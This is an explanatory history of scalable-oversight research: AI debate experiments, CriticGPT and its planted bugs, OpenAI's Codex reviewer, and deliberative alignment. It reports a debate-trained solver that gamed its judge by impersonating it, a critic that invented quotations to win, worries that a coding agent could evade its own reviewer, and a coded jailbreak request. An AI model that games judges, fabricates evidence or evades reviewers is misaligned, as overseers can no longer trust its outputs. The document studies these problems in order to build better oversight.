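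Results with AI judges were uneven. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. This matters because training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would want to use AI judges.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied whether rhetoric could sway human judges. They generated debates about detective puzzles with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to include more words, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Across 369 judges, this moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

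The title claims more than the experiment showed. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the new rhetoric. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can expose such tricks. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect was probably larger than typical rhetoric would produce. But training rewards a model for whatever wins, so it might find techniques at least as effective.

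### Training with debate

That is a reason to use debate to train models as well as to test finished ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether the final answers were correct. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight attempts, the solver received a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution and received the remaining 0.25.

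Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without the critic, and a model trained with an answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak because developers cannot tell when to stop training if they have no answer key.

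The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more reliable, but Kenton and colleagues still thought models would probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restricted them. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because false claims are easier to expose there than in questions such as whether advice is wise.

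This work is linked to Sparrow through Greig, the Sparrow co-author from Irving's team, who was one of its four equal contributors. Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah were also authors. DeepMind's safety researchers now call such methods "amplified oversight".

### Irving after DeepMind

Irving moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose website listed him as chief scientist, and kept working on the theory of debate there. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe.

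In June 2026 Irving and other researchers from AISI and the research organisation Timaeus launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, he announced its new name, Resolution, explaining that a friend and former colleague had recently launched a startup called Sequent. In July the charitable funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to the nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

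Debate is now one of several approaches. Resolution's launch post pairs scalable oversight with the theory of how neural networks learn, because a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate does not help if training never reaches that strategy. The founders want guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about training, but do not expect to prove them for actual neural networks.

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). But he expects a difficult change once models pass human intelligence, according to the interview summary *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good. After that,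 models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

Existing experiments give some reason to worry about that change. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

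## What Glaese, McAleese and Trebacz took to OpenAI

By the summer of 2024, three of Sparrow's main authors had moved to OpenAI. McAleese and Trebacz were training a model to criticise other models' work, and Glaese ran the team that collected human judgements for OpenAI's research. Much of this resembles what Irving's team had planned in May 2022, but the resemblance does not show that the three brought the ideas with them, because researchers at rival labs read the same papers and run into the same problems. Shared authors and explicit citations are better evidence of where an idea came from.

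### A critic trained on planted bugs

The clearest continuation is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in computer code. It reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then writes a critique in which each complaint refers to a quoted part of the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even experts would lose the ability to judge ChatGPT's answers unaided, so they wanted to give such critiques to the people who rate those answers.

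Training a critic raises the same problem as the bridge example, because a rater who cannot see what is wrong with an answer cannot tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers got around this by paying contractors to insert mistakes into the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT had written a Python function that makes n empty lists. Its code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates a new list each time. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`, which looks like a tidier way to do the same thing but repeats a single list n times. With three lists, adding a 5 to the first should give [[5], [], []], but the altered code gives [[5], [5], [5]].

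The contractor then described the bug as if she had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. She also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. If the critic found it every time, she was supposed to plant a subtler one. Next she compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on her own description. She scored each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it left out anything serious and whether it invented problems.

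The rest was ordinary RLHF, based on the contractors' overall rankings of the critiques. The planted bugs seem to have mattered a good deal. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although the researchers used GPT-4 rather than people to judge that comparison.

After training, the researchers added a search. Their software sampled 28 candidate critiques of each answer, forcing the critic to highlight passages to complain about, and chose the one with the highest value of

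score = r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of highlighted passages and λ sets how much each extra complaint is worth. Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more trivial and invented ones. A higher λ makes the critic more thorough and a lower one makes it more cautious, with no need to retrain it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

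### What the critic caught

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. When contractors compared critiques of code with planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs. The researchers thought the reviewers caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know particular software libraries. The researchers were sure some people could beat the model.

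The preference was weaker for bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), by McAleese and Trebacz, gives the same figure for a comparison between CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, so one of the two descriptions is probably mistaken. An earlier rater had noticed all these bugs, so the test left out the natural mistakes that people are most likely to miss.

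Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than the model's own. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone, though more than contractors did without it. They apparently helped mainly by deleting bad complaints, since they often removed the model's comments and less often added new ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. Some of the gap may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.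 The critic still found hundreds of errors in the training data that a paid rater had missed.

The researchers did not test whether critic-assisted ratings produce better models, which is the main reason to want better ratings. Doing so would have meant training one model on critic-assisted ratings and another on ordinary ratings, which would have been expensive. They warned that a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. They used short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines. Their critic still invented problems at a high rate.

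They also thought that a single critique might be much weaker than debate. No model replies to CriticGPT's critiques. A model defending the list function could have replied that the bug was harmless because the rest of the program never changes the lists, and the critic would then have had to show where the program does change them. Without that exchange, a false but plausible complaint succeeds unless the reader spots the error. In DeepMind's 2026 debate training, the critic invented quotations when its judge was weak, which suggests that this is a real danger.

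### Where the idea came from

The CriticGPT paper shares two authors with Sparrow and cites Irving's 2018 debate paper. It also fits the May 2022 plan's looser reading of debate, that agents should critique themselves. But it cites neither Sparrow nor GopherCite. McAleese and colleagues named the 2022 critique study by Saunders and colleagues as their closest predecessor. That study was done at OpenAI while McAleese and Trebacz were still at DeepMind.

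Jan Leike co-wrote both OpenAI papers. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose scalable oversight group produced CriticGPT. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. The CriticGPT paper appeared a month later.

Irving had earlier brought debate from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Leike had taken recursive reward modelling from DeepMind to OpenAI. McAleese and colleagues described critique as the first step of recursive reward modelling. McAleese and Trebacz brought experience of running this kind of project with human raters, but they joined a line of critique research that OpenAI already had. Asking whether a critique mentions one particular bug is much like asking whether Sparrow broke one particular rule, and looking for bugs that the current critic misses is much like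 adversarial probing. Either practice could have come from DeepMind, but no citation shows that it did.

McAleese's later papers move away from the subject. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 paper with Leike on making models' outputs easier to follow, and then *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The second paper is about capability, specifically how well models program when they work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to his public profile, McAleese later moved to Anthropic.

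### Code review in daily use

Trebacz kept working on how to check code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trebacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described an automatic reviewer that they had trained as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They wrote that CriticGPT had "shaped our methods" but was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT reviewed one short answer at a time, whereas the new reviewer can read a whole code base and run programs. Two co-authors, Albin Cassirer and Thibault Sottiaux, had also worked on DeepMind's Gopher model with Irving, Glaese and McAleese.

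A paid contractor has to read whatever critique she receives, but a busy programmer can switch the reviewer off. Trebacz and colleagues therefore accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They wanted comments for which this quantity is as large as possible:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Each C is a cost, measured here in minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking any comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 30. A warning about a serious bug has a 60% chance of being right and would save two hours if it is, so its value is 72 − 10 − 12 = 50 minutes. A remark about a badly named variable has a 90% chance of being right but would save only five minutes. Its value is 4.5 − 10 − 3 = −8.5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

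By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is good evidence that people found the system useful, but we can learn little from it about which bugs the system missed, because it doesn't comment on bugs it fails to notice.

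The reviewer and the agent that writes the code are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and the agent could learn to produce code that gets past the reviewer. Trebacz and colleagues couldn't measure this directly, so they compared how often authors acted on the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for changes written by people, which they took to mean that the reviewer worked about as well on both. In a separate test on known bugs, however, the reviewer's performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when they gave it less time to think.

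Trebacz described a more basic problem in a 2025 talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Even the very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer's comments found it hard to tell which ones were correct in code they did not maintain. More than once, Trebacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then spent an hour digging and found that Codex was right and "I was the fool". A critique shows programmers where to look, but they still have to check whether it is right, and under pressure they may skip that work. Trebacz was already seeing people rely on the reviewer as if its approval meant the code was safe.

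Her next project, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trebacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), used a separate AI agent to approve or refuse a coding agent's riskier requests in place of the user.

### Glaese on experts and tests

At OpenAI, Glaese first worked more closely with raters. At OpenAI's *AI Trainer Community Mixer* (2024), where the host introduced her as head of human data, she told contractors that better models needed "true experts who can supervise them and evaluate them". Irving had been more doubtful about how much experts could solve. A coding benchmark Glaese's team helped build illustrates both views.

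SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. An AI agent receives a description of a problem and tries to fix it, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by hiring almost a hundred software engineers to remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark, with three of them judging each task independently. OpenAI stopped using the set in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

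Glaese and her colleague Olivia Watkins explained the decision in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. Engineers had re-examined 138 suspect tasks and found faults in more than half. Some tests rejected good solutions because they required a specific function name that wasn't in the description. Some of the answers had also been in models' training data. The team discovered this partly by reading GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which included a detail that was not in the task but came from a later version of the software.

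Three independent experts had missed many of these faults, and Glaese said that perhaps there should have been more reviews. Watkins offered a better explanation, that a flaw in a task is much easier to notice when a capable model's best attempt is available for comparison. This is an argument for scalable oversight, because the models' attempts helped people find mistakes in their own test even though nobody had trained the models to point them out.

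Glaese wanted to keep automatic tests, which are quick and make it easy to compare models across the industry. But she objected that passing them does not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Maintainers also care whether it is clear, easy to maintain and written the way their team likes to work. She thought asking people was a good way to find out, though slower and more complicated. OpenAI had done this for GDPval, a test of professional work, by hiring people from each occupation to write tasks, reference answers and marking guides.

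### Policies that a model learns to read

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI relied much less on human judgements of individual answers. The method teaches a reasoning model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to think about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) lists Glaese last among its 15 authors, a place that often goes to a senior researcher, though it does not show what she contributed.

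OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety material. It then adds the relevant policy to a conversation and has a model write its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on what remains, so that the model has to apply the policy from memory. Finally, OpenAI improves the reasoning through reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

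In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple code to ask how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing him, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, identifies the code as a trick and refuses.

With Sparrow, by contrast, people judged conversations against one rule at a time, and the model had to infer the intended behaviour from scores based on their judgements. OpenAI criticised this general approach for making models work out the standard from examples. Learning the text of a policy should help a model with unfamiliar cases, such as a coded request that no rater saw. It also allows longer policies, since rules no longer have to be short enough for raters to apply one at a time.

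The drawback is that people check less of the process. They write the policies, but no person has to label the answers used in training, so if the reward model misapplies a policy, training will pass the mistake on. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attempts to trick it better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was a different model that could reason at length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching it the policies.

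The case that deliberative alignment drew on Sparrow is weaker than the case that CriticGPT did. Glaese worked on both Sparrow and deliberative alignment, but OpenAI did not mention Sparrow. It compared deliberative alignment with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on feedback from a model that applies written principles.

Shah and Irving also asked in 2022 whether an agent's explanation matches the process that produced its answer. In an October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mentioned that people had become less able to monitor OpenAI's "Astra-class" models by reading their written reasoning. Korbak had worked on finding the cause before OpenAI dismissed all three.

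In February 2026 Glaese told Latent Space that she was a vice president of research in charge of OpenAI's Codex, human data and alignment teams. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that in July OpenAI made her vice president of research and safety, and its safety teams began reporting to her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese's earlier role had already raised that issue on a smaller scale, since she managed both the team building OpenAI's coding agent and the team responsible for alignment.
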